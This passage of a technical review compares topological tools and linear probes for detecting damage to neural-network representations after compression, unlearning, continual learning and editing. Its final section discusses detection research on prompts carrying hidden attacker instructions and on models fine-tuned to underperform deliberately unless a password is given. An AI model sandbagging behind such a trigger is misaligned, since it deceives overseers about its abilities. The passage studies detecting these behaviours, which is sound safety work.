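Athreya and Rosen rounded the weights of a vision transformer to 8 bits and compared its H0 clusters before and after, using 200 images from ten classes. They measured homogeneity, a score that is high when the images of each class stay together in a few clusters. Homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11, while accuracy fell from 96 to 94 per cent. They conclude that the clusters reveal damage that a small drop in accuracy would not show.

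The drop in layer 10 is only moderately larger than the variation in their own measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, the same uncompressed model has a homogeneity of 0.77 in that layer, not 0.71. The two analyses may cut the clusters at different scales, but a developer would also have to choose a scale. Athreya and Rosen also found that compressing ResNet-50 shifted its clusters while accuracy stayed at 89.5 per cent. The shift could be hidden damage or a false alarm, and it is impossible to tell which from clusters and accuracy alone.

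In *TopoQuant*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) tested language models at several levels of compression, from 8 bits down to 2. They treated each attention weight matrix, rather than the activations, as a point cloud, computed its H0 barcode with cosine distance, and measured how far the barcode moved from that of the original matrix. For comparison, they recorded which three earlier tokens the last token of a prompt attended to most, and measured how closely the original and compressed models agreed on them, where 1 means the three tokens are always the same.

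The barcodes hardly moved between 8 and 5 bits, and changed sharply below 4 bits. These are the agreement scores on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Precision | Llama 3.2 3B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 5 bits | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 4 bits | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 3 bits | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
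| 2 bits | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Rababah and colleagues write that agreement at 5 bits and above typically exceeds 0.98, but the two Llama models score far below that even at 8 bits. Their scores hardly change between 8 and 4 bits, so rounding is probably not the main reason. Some other difference between the two versions, or in how their attention was recorded, seems more likely, and if the disagreement is real, the barcodes did not show it.

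Rababah and colleagues next tried to predict the agreement in each block of a model. The barcode distances alone explained at most 41 per cent of the variation. The number of bits and the position of the block, which a developer knows without measuring anything, explained up to 75 per cent, and all three together explained up to 85 per cent. The barcodes therefore add some information but are the weaker predictor. The predictors did not include the size of the rounding error, which may provide the same extra information without topology.

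Computing the barcodes and attention scores for Llama 3.1 8B took about a fifth as long as running the ARC benchmark for most precisions. But the rows of a weight matrix do not correspond to months or any other concepts, so the method could not show which relation the compression had damaged.

Researchers have so far used topology in pruning, which removes parts of a model, mainly to choose what to remove. *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often new topological features appear from one layer to the next and how long they last. Rair and colleagues note that an earlier version of this work used such measurements to find redundant layers. A natural next step would be to compute the barcodes again after pruning.

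### Unlearning and continual learning

Unlearning causes both intended and unintended changes in a model's representations. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) separates the two by measuring a distance based on principal component analysis separately on the material the model should forget and the material it should retain. Drift on the retained material may be damage. The paper argues that large weight changes across many layers cause lasting drift, while smaller changes stay local and reversible. Researchers could compute barcodes or SRTD-lite on the same two sets, but published measurements after unlearning seem to be geometric rather than topological.

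*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares unlearned networks with a stronger reference, a classifier retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Ideally, an unlearned network's activations would resemble those of the retrained one. Several unlearning methods instead collapsed the class clusters, and many left the activations more similar to the original network's than to the retrained one's, although the outputs looked right. Persistent homology would suit this comparison because a collapse of clusters should shorten the longest H0 bars, and barcodes don't depend on the orientation of activations, which differs between separately trained networks.

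Retraining is rarely possible for a large language model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what such a model knows. As a substitute for a model that lacks the knowledge, they ask ordinary models about authors invented for a benchmark, whom no model could have learned about. This gives a reference for missing knowledge, but not for how the remaining knowledge should be arranged.

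Continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks, has a clearer reference for comparison because the network should still be able to do the earlier tasks. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) measures the difference between the activations of two snapshots of a network. Its theory and image experiments indicate that forgetting is faster and more severe in deeper layers, and slower in wider networks. This fits the pattern Świder found in the barcodes of fine-tuned networks.

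*Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) measures how far each activation moves during one pass through the training data to look for early signs of forgetting. This takes little compute and tracks individual inputs, but on the ring of months it would rate the harmless quarter turn as worse than the swap.

Some training methods use persistent homology to prevent changes in structure. Athreya and Rosen mention autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data) trained with a penalty for losing the topological structure of the input. A developer could add a similar penalty to fine-tuning to keep the barcode of the months close to the original. The barcode would then be useless as a check on the result, because training would have optimised it directly. The penalty also wouldn't prevent the swap, which leaves the barcode unchanged.

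## Comparison with linear probes

A linear probe tests for one named property, such as which month a sentence mentions. Unlike computing a barcode, training a probe requires labels, but it takes little computing time and the probe's accuracy is easy to interpret. Topological methods are therefore worth the extra work only if they detect damage that probes miss.

### Probe accuracy before and after an update

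Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned the probe into a test of forgetting. They trained a linear classifier on a network's activations for an old task, let the network learn a new task, and trained a second classifier on the new activations for the old data. Representation forgetting is the drop in test accuracy from the first classifier to the second:

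*T*(*W*ₐ*f*ₐ(*X*), *Y*) − *T*(*W*ᵦ*f*ᵦ(*X*), *Y*).

Here *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ are the network before and after the new training, *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ are the two classifiers, *X* and *Y* are the old inputs and labels, and *T* is accuracy on test data.

Researchers train a second classifier because a network can give wrong outputs while still holding the information needed for the right ones. If new training only shuffled the order of the features that feed the output layer, the network would fail the old task completely without losing any information about the data. Rotating the months by a quarter turn has the same effect when the next layer has not rotated to match.

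Davari and colleagues trained an image network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. The network's own accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply, but linear probe accuracy fell much less. Plain fine-tuning could rival two methods designed to prevent forgetting. The strongest protection against forgetting preserved the most knowledge of ImageNet, but that network reached only 42.1 per cent accuracy on the indoor scenes, compared with 56.9 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

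The difference in probe accuracy has a sign, unlike most measures of structure, so it shows whether a change harms or helps the old task. Davari and colleagues point out that CKA cannot distinguish the two. *R*, SRTD-lite and the distance between two barcodes cannot either.

### Refitted, frozen and relational probes

This test uses two linear probes. A frozen probe, trained before the update and reused unchanged, shows whether the information is still in the same place in the activations. A second probe, refitted after the update, shows whether the activations still contain the information in any linear form.

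Probes usually predict a label, but a relational probe predicts a relation, such as a month's position in the yearly cycle. For months, the probe is a linear regression with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the month's angle on a circle. Engels and colleagues used this kind of probe in their experiments on the circular representation of months.

On the ideal ring, a label probe can score each month by the dot product of the activation with that month's original position, and choose the month with the highest score. The correct month scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.866, so the probe labels all twelve months correctly.

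A refitted label probe still labels all 12 months correctly after each of the three changes. For the quarter turn and the swap, it only has to learn the new positions. When July is at the centre, the probe can give it a constant score of 0.5. All other months score 0 at the centre, so July scores highest there, and on the ring the correct month's score of 1 exceeds July's 0.5. This works only if the probe learns the twelve scores together. A separate yes-or-no probe for July would fail, because no straight line separates the centre from the ring around it.

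So the refitted label probe misses both kinds of damage, because its accuracy depends on whether the twelve months are distinguishable, not on their order.

The frozen label probe gets 0 of 12 months right after the quarter turn, because it labels every month as the one three months later. After the swap of March and September, it gets 10 right, because it mistakes each of those two months for the other. With July at the centre, it gets the other eleven right, but all twelve labels tie with a score of 0 for July.

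A frozen probe's score of zero after a rotation may be a false alarm if the later layers have adapted to the rotation. This can happen in ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer. An edit with ROME changes only one weight matrix, so the later layers cannot compensate for a rotation, and a frozen probe is a fair stand-in for the layers that read the edited activations.

A refitted position probe does better. We can score it by *R*² (unrelated to the distortion *R*), the share of the variation in the months' true positions that it predicts. *R*² is 1 after the quarter turn, because a linear regression can undo a rotation. It is 0.556 after the swap and 0.924 with July at the centre.

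This probe is less good at locating the damage. After the swap, the best fit flattens the ring to a third of its height, which puts February at January's angle. Only June and December keep their correct angles. March and September still have the largest errors, at 1.33 each, while no other month's error exceeds 0.58.

After the quarter turn, a frozen position probe places every month 90 degrees off. The error is the same for all twelve months, so subtracting it makes them all correct. After the swap, the probe places March and September 180 degrees off and the other ten months correctly. When July is at the centre, its angle is undefined.

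In a real model, a rotation would probably move the ring out of the plane that the probe measures, and the probe's outputs would shrink almost to zero. The developer would therefore first have to find the rotation that best aligns the new activations with the old ones. This alignment cannot repair the damage, because a rotation preserves distances. After the swap, even the best rotation leaves March and September each 2 units from their old positions.

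### All the tools on the three changes

A reliable detector should ignore the quarter turn and respond to both the swap and July's move:

| Tool | (a) Quarter turn | (b) March and September swap | (c) July at the centre | Right on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode, bottleneck distance for H1 | 0 | 0 | 0.607 | No |
| Mapper, shape of the graph | Ring | Ring | Broken ring | No |
| Zigzag persistence, two neighbours | Loop continues | Loop ends | Depends on ties | Uncertain |
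| *R* | 0 | 0.375 | 0.179 | Yes |
| CKA (1 means no change) | 1 | 0.556 | 0.927 | Yes |
| Representational similarity analysis (1 means no change) | 1 | 0.504 | 0.865 | Yes |
| RTD, average of both directions | 0 | 1.929 | 0.482 | Yes |
| RTD-lite, each direction | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.482 | No |
| SRTD-lite | 0 | 2.276 | 0.482 | Yes |
| Refitted label probe | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | No |
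| Frozen label probe | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12, July tied | No |
| Refitted position probe, *R*² | 1 | 0.556 | 0.924 | Yes |
| Frozen position probe | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12, July has no angle | No |
| Frozen position probe after undoing a common rotation | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12, July has no angle | Yes |

Every tool that succeeds uses both the identities of the months and their arrangement, whereas the barcode uses only the arrangement and the refitted label probe uses only the identities.

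The refitted position probe also gives the right result for the harmless squeeze of the ring to half its height, which *R*, CKA and SRTD-lite scored as worse than July's move to the centre. Its *R*² stays at 1 because a regression can stretch the ring back. The probe's *R*² is unaffected by any change that an invertible linear map can undo, and the next layer's weights can compensate for the same changes.

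Probes are also less sensitive to noise, because a position probe uses only two directions instead of all 4,096 dimensions. Noise of 0.05 per coordinate changes a month's angle in the probe's plane by only about 3 degrees, while neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. Even at 0.1, where the loop in the barcode hardly stands out from random variation, a frozen position probe would misidentify only about one month in a hundred, if the developer had enough sentences to find the right two directions.

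A linear probe can only test a relation that someone has named in advance. A probe for the months will not detect damage to the days of the week, or to a cycle that nobody knew the model had. A barcode can reveal a cycle like that, and SRTD-lite can compare thousands of concepts without anyone specifying how they are related.

### Information that outlasts the output

Several studies from 2026 used probes to check whether networks had really lost what they no longer produced. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, removed one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, from an image network. They compared seven unlearning methods with networks retrained from scratch without that class. They then fitted a new probe to the labels of all ten classes. The first three columns of figures are percentages:

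| Network | Own accuracy, forgotten class | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, other classes | CKA with retrained networks, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 0.916 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 | 0.750 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 0.044 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 | 0.897 |
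| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.5 | 0.891 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 0.786 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 | 0.915 |

With four methods, a linear probe still recognised 70 to 83 per cent of images from the forgotten class, although the networks themselves hardly ever predicted that class. A probe on the retrained network, which had never seen the class, recognised 45.1 per cent of the images by relying on features learned from the other nine classes. The right baseline is therefore 45.1 per cent rather than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

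The nine other classes matter more for detecting damage, because the networks were supposed to keep them. UNSIR clearly damaged them. SCRUB is harder to judge. Its probe accuracy on these classes is almost the same as the original's, and its own accuracy is 99.0 per cent, but its CKA of 0.819 is well below the range of 0.914 to 0.936 that Yong and colleagues found among ten retrained networks. SCRUB may have disturbed relations among the classes that a label probe cannot detect, or it may have rearranged them harmlessly. A relational probe could help distinguish these cases, for example by testing whether the activations still reflect which classes look alike.

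Continual learning can produce an even wider gap between outputs and probes. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an image network on ten tasks of ten classes each, with no protection against forgetting. By the end, its accuracy on the first task had fallen from 54.8 per cent to zero. Refitted probes gave these results for the first task:

| Part of the network | Probe accuracy after the first task | Probe accuracy after all ten |
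|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Block 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Block 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Block 4 | 61.6% | 46.8% |

Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access knowledge, concentrated at the output, and that the knowledge largely survives. As further evidence, they froze the rest of the network and trained a new output layer, which restored accuracy to 41.5 per cent.

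The evidence is strongest for the last block, which kept about three quarters of its probe accuracy while the network's own accuracy dropped to zero. The early blocks are weaker evidence because their probe accuracy was higher than the network's own accuracy ever was, and it rose slightly during training on other tasks. It therefore probably reflects general image features more than information retained from the first task. A probe on an untrained network would have given a useful baseline.

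The numbers are also less precise than they look. The new output layer and the probe on the final activations seem to be the same test, yet their results differ by 5 percentage points. The paper also gives the first task's original accuracy as 63.0 per cent in one place, and using that figure would lower the recovered share from 76 to 66 per cent.

### Hidden or lost

A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy could mean that information has moved or that it has disappeared. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two for features finer than whole classes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations for the first task. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features often correspond to recurring visual patterns, and the researchers treated them as stand-ins for concepts.

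After the image network had learned a later task, they followed each concept through up to three checks:

1. They tested whether the old autoencoder still found the concept active.
2. If not, they fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones and tested again.
3. If the concept was still missing, they trained a probe to predict it from the new activations.

Many concepts disappeared at the first step and returned at the second, and none failed all three. But Filus and colleagues counted a concept as lost only if the probe's F1 score was exactly zero, meaning that it correctly identified no images containing the concept. A probe could perform very badly and still pass this test. The scores varied widely, and with some training methods they fell as the network learned more tasks.

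Two training methods ranked differently on output accuracy and on how well probes could predict concepts. With two tasks from CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task fell from 93.4 to 85.6 per cent with DER++, which replays stored examples, and from 72.3 to 46.1 per cent with EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. But probes could predict the missing concepts considerably better after EWC. A developer who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that EWC damaged the representations more.

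The linear map also recovered most of the accuracy of frozen probes. However, a general linear map can undo more kinds of change than a rotation can. It can undo a squeeze and, if there are more dimensions than concepts, the swap of March and September. Filus and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting the map on many images and testing it on others. Even so, the network contains no such map, so it may be unable to use a concept that returns only after mapping.

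### When the information disappears

Luo and colleagues came closest to using a relational probe. They studied models that stopped producing half of the expansions in an artificial grammar. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to identify which symbol an expansion came from, using only text with the kept expansions, and then tested it on text in which that symbol had a dropped expansion.

The probe can pass this test only if the model represents the dropped expansions the same way as the kept ones. The test therefore tests for a relation between expansions, namely that they mean the same thing, even though the probe outputs a label. The probe's accuracy fell only on the slower of the two timescales, long after the model's outputs had changed.

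The time until the outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, while the time until the probe failed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. With a third of the learning rate, the outputs therefore take 3 times as long to change and the probe takes 9 times as long to fail. This pattern would be expected if updates in a consistent direction change the outputs, while random variation in the updates slowly degrades the representations.

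Luo and colleagues also prevented the loss by pulling the weights strongly enough towards their original values during fine-tuning. Probe accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent throughout, and the model still learned to stop producing the dropped expansions. A strong pull towards zero made the probe fail earlier.

These results come from small transformers. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers found a similar separation only in some cases.

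### Memorised and unused information

A probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019, as Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) note in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*. Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task, which gives each word a random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so if it does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is poor evidence of structure in the activations.

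A control task for the months would put them in a random order around the circle. In the plane of the ideal ring, a refitted position probe would reach an average *R*² of only 0.18 on random orders. With eleven or more dimensions, it could fit every order perfectly, because twelve points in general position can be mapped to any twelve targets. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the probe's *R*² after the swap would rise from 0.556 to 1, and it would no longer detect the damage.

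To solve this, the developer has to hold out whole months, training the probe on eleven and predicting the position of the twelfth. Testing on new sentences is not enough, because they contain the same twelve months. Reducing the activations to a few main directions first also helps. On the ideal ring after the swap, a probe trained without March places it at September's angle. With July at the centre, a probe trained without July places it there. Probes tested this way make no errors on the intact ring or after the quarter turn.

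The test makes only twelve predictions, and damage to one month can spoil the predictions for others. After the swap, only the predictions for June and December have the correct angle, because every other prediction relies on training data that includes March, September or both. A larger set of concepts would reduce this problem.

Another objection to linear probes is that they may detect information the network does not use. Yong and colleagues give a short proof. Let *W* be the weights of the output layer and *z* a vector for which *Wz* = 0. Adding *z* to the activation *h* of every image in one class leaves the output unchanged, since *W*(*h* + *z*) = *Wh*, but a probe can detect the shift. If an update later removed *z*, probe accuracy could fall without affecting the network's behaviour.

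Trained networks carry some information in this ignored part of their activations. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk trained networks to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photos and projected the ignored part onto 256 fixed random directions. During training, these projections became slightly more closely related to how large the network's final error would be at each point. The relationship remained weak, rising from 0.009 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

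Relearning experiments show the gap between readable and usable more clearly. Yong and colleagues retrained their unlearned networks with five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the training images) until accuracy on that class reached 90 per cent:

| Network | Probe accuracy before relearning | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
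| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | – |

Probe accuracy predicted relearning poorly. Amnesiac had the highest probe accuracy in this group but never recovered, while SCRUB had about the same probe accuracy as the retrained network and recovered roughly ten times as fast. SCRUB's speed is misleading, though, because relearning reduced its accuracy on the other classes to zero.

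Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of lost structure. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, relearning the dropped expansions began to take longer while probe accuracy was still close to 100 per cent. Longer fine-tuning had made these expansions progressively less likely, so relearning them took more steps even though the representations were intact.

Their study also provides good evidence that the model used the structure, because the model became worse at interpreting dropped expansions in context as the representations decayed. For the months, Engels and colleagues tested this directly by moving activations to another month's position.

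### Barcodes and probes on the same model

Fay and colleagues presented a direct comparison at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The task was to distinguish ordinary prompts from prompts that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. In all six models, a logistic regression trained on barcode summaries classified every test sample correctly at every layer they checked. For Mistral 7B, they also trained three linear methods on the activations themselves. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

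| Layer | Barcode summaries | Linear discriminant analysis | Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, compressed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.5 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67.3 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

From layer 8 onwards, the linear methods score at or near 100 per cent on the original activations, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Fay and colleagues write that barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, especially in early layers. On the original activations, they do so mainly in layer 1, and even there linear discriminant analysis is only half a percentage point behind.

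The larger gaps appear when an autoencoder first compresses each activation to 128 numbers. But linear discriminant analysis still scores at least 99.5 per cent on the compressed activations in every layer, so the information must still be linearly decodable. Logistic regression's low scores probably come from how the researchers fitted it.

Classifying a barcode is also much easier than classifying a single activation, as the probe has to do, because each barcode summarises 4,096 activations from the same type of prompt. Even a weak probe becomes accurate when its predictions for many activations are combined. At layer 8, logistic regression on compressed activations is right 62.3 per cent of the time. A majority vote over its predictions for 100 activations of one type would be right about 99 per cent of the time, if the errors were independent and equally common for both types. Under the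 same assumptions, a majority vote over 4,096 activations would almost always be right, even with a probe that was right only 55 per cent of the time.

A perfect score is also less conclusive than it sounds. Each layer had 64 samples of each type, and 30 per cent of them went into the test set, or about 38 test cases. Even if these were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8 per cent. They were not independent, because the samples overlapped so much that the same activations must often have appeared in both the training and test sets.

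Fay and colleagues present barcodes mainly as a way to see how the two clouds differ in shape, which a probe doesn't show, rather than as a better classifier. In most models and layers, the prompts with hidden instructions formed a more spread-out cloud with fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer.

The mean death of the H0 bars was the most informative feature in every layer of Mistral 7B. It mainly reflects how far apart neighbouring points are, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour might separate the two types of prompt equally well. That distance would have been a better baseline than a probe on single activations.

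Their second experiment is closer to an update. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to underperform deliberately unless the prompt contained a password, and compared activations with and without it. In Llama, loops appeared later in the underperforming state at all five layers. In Mistral, they appeared later in layers 1 and 8 but earlier in layers 16, 24 and 32. A detector that relied on the same change of shape in every layer of both models would have failed.

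Both experiments compare two types of input to the same set of weights, so neither tests for damage, which requires comparing the same inputs before and after the weights change. Researchers could run a fairer test on Nishi and colleagues' edited rings by comparing barcodes, SRTD-lite and *R* with position probes trained on some of the entities and tested on others.
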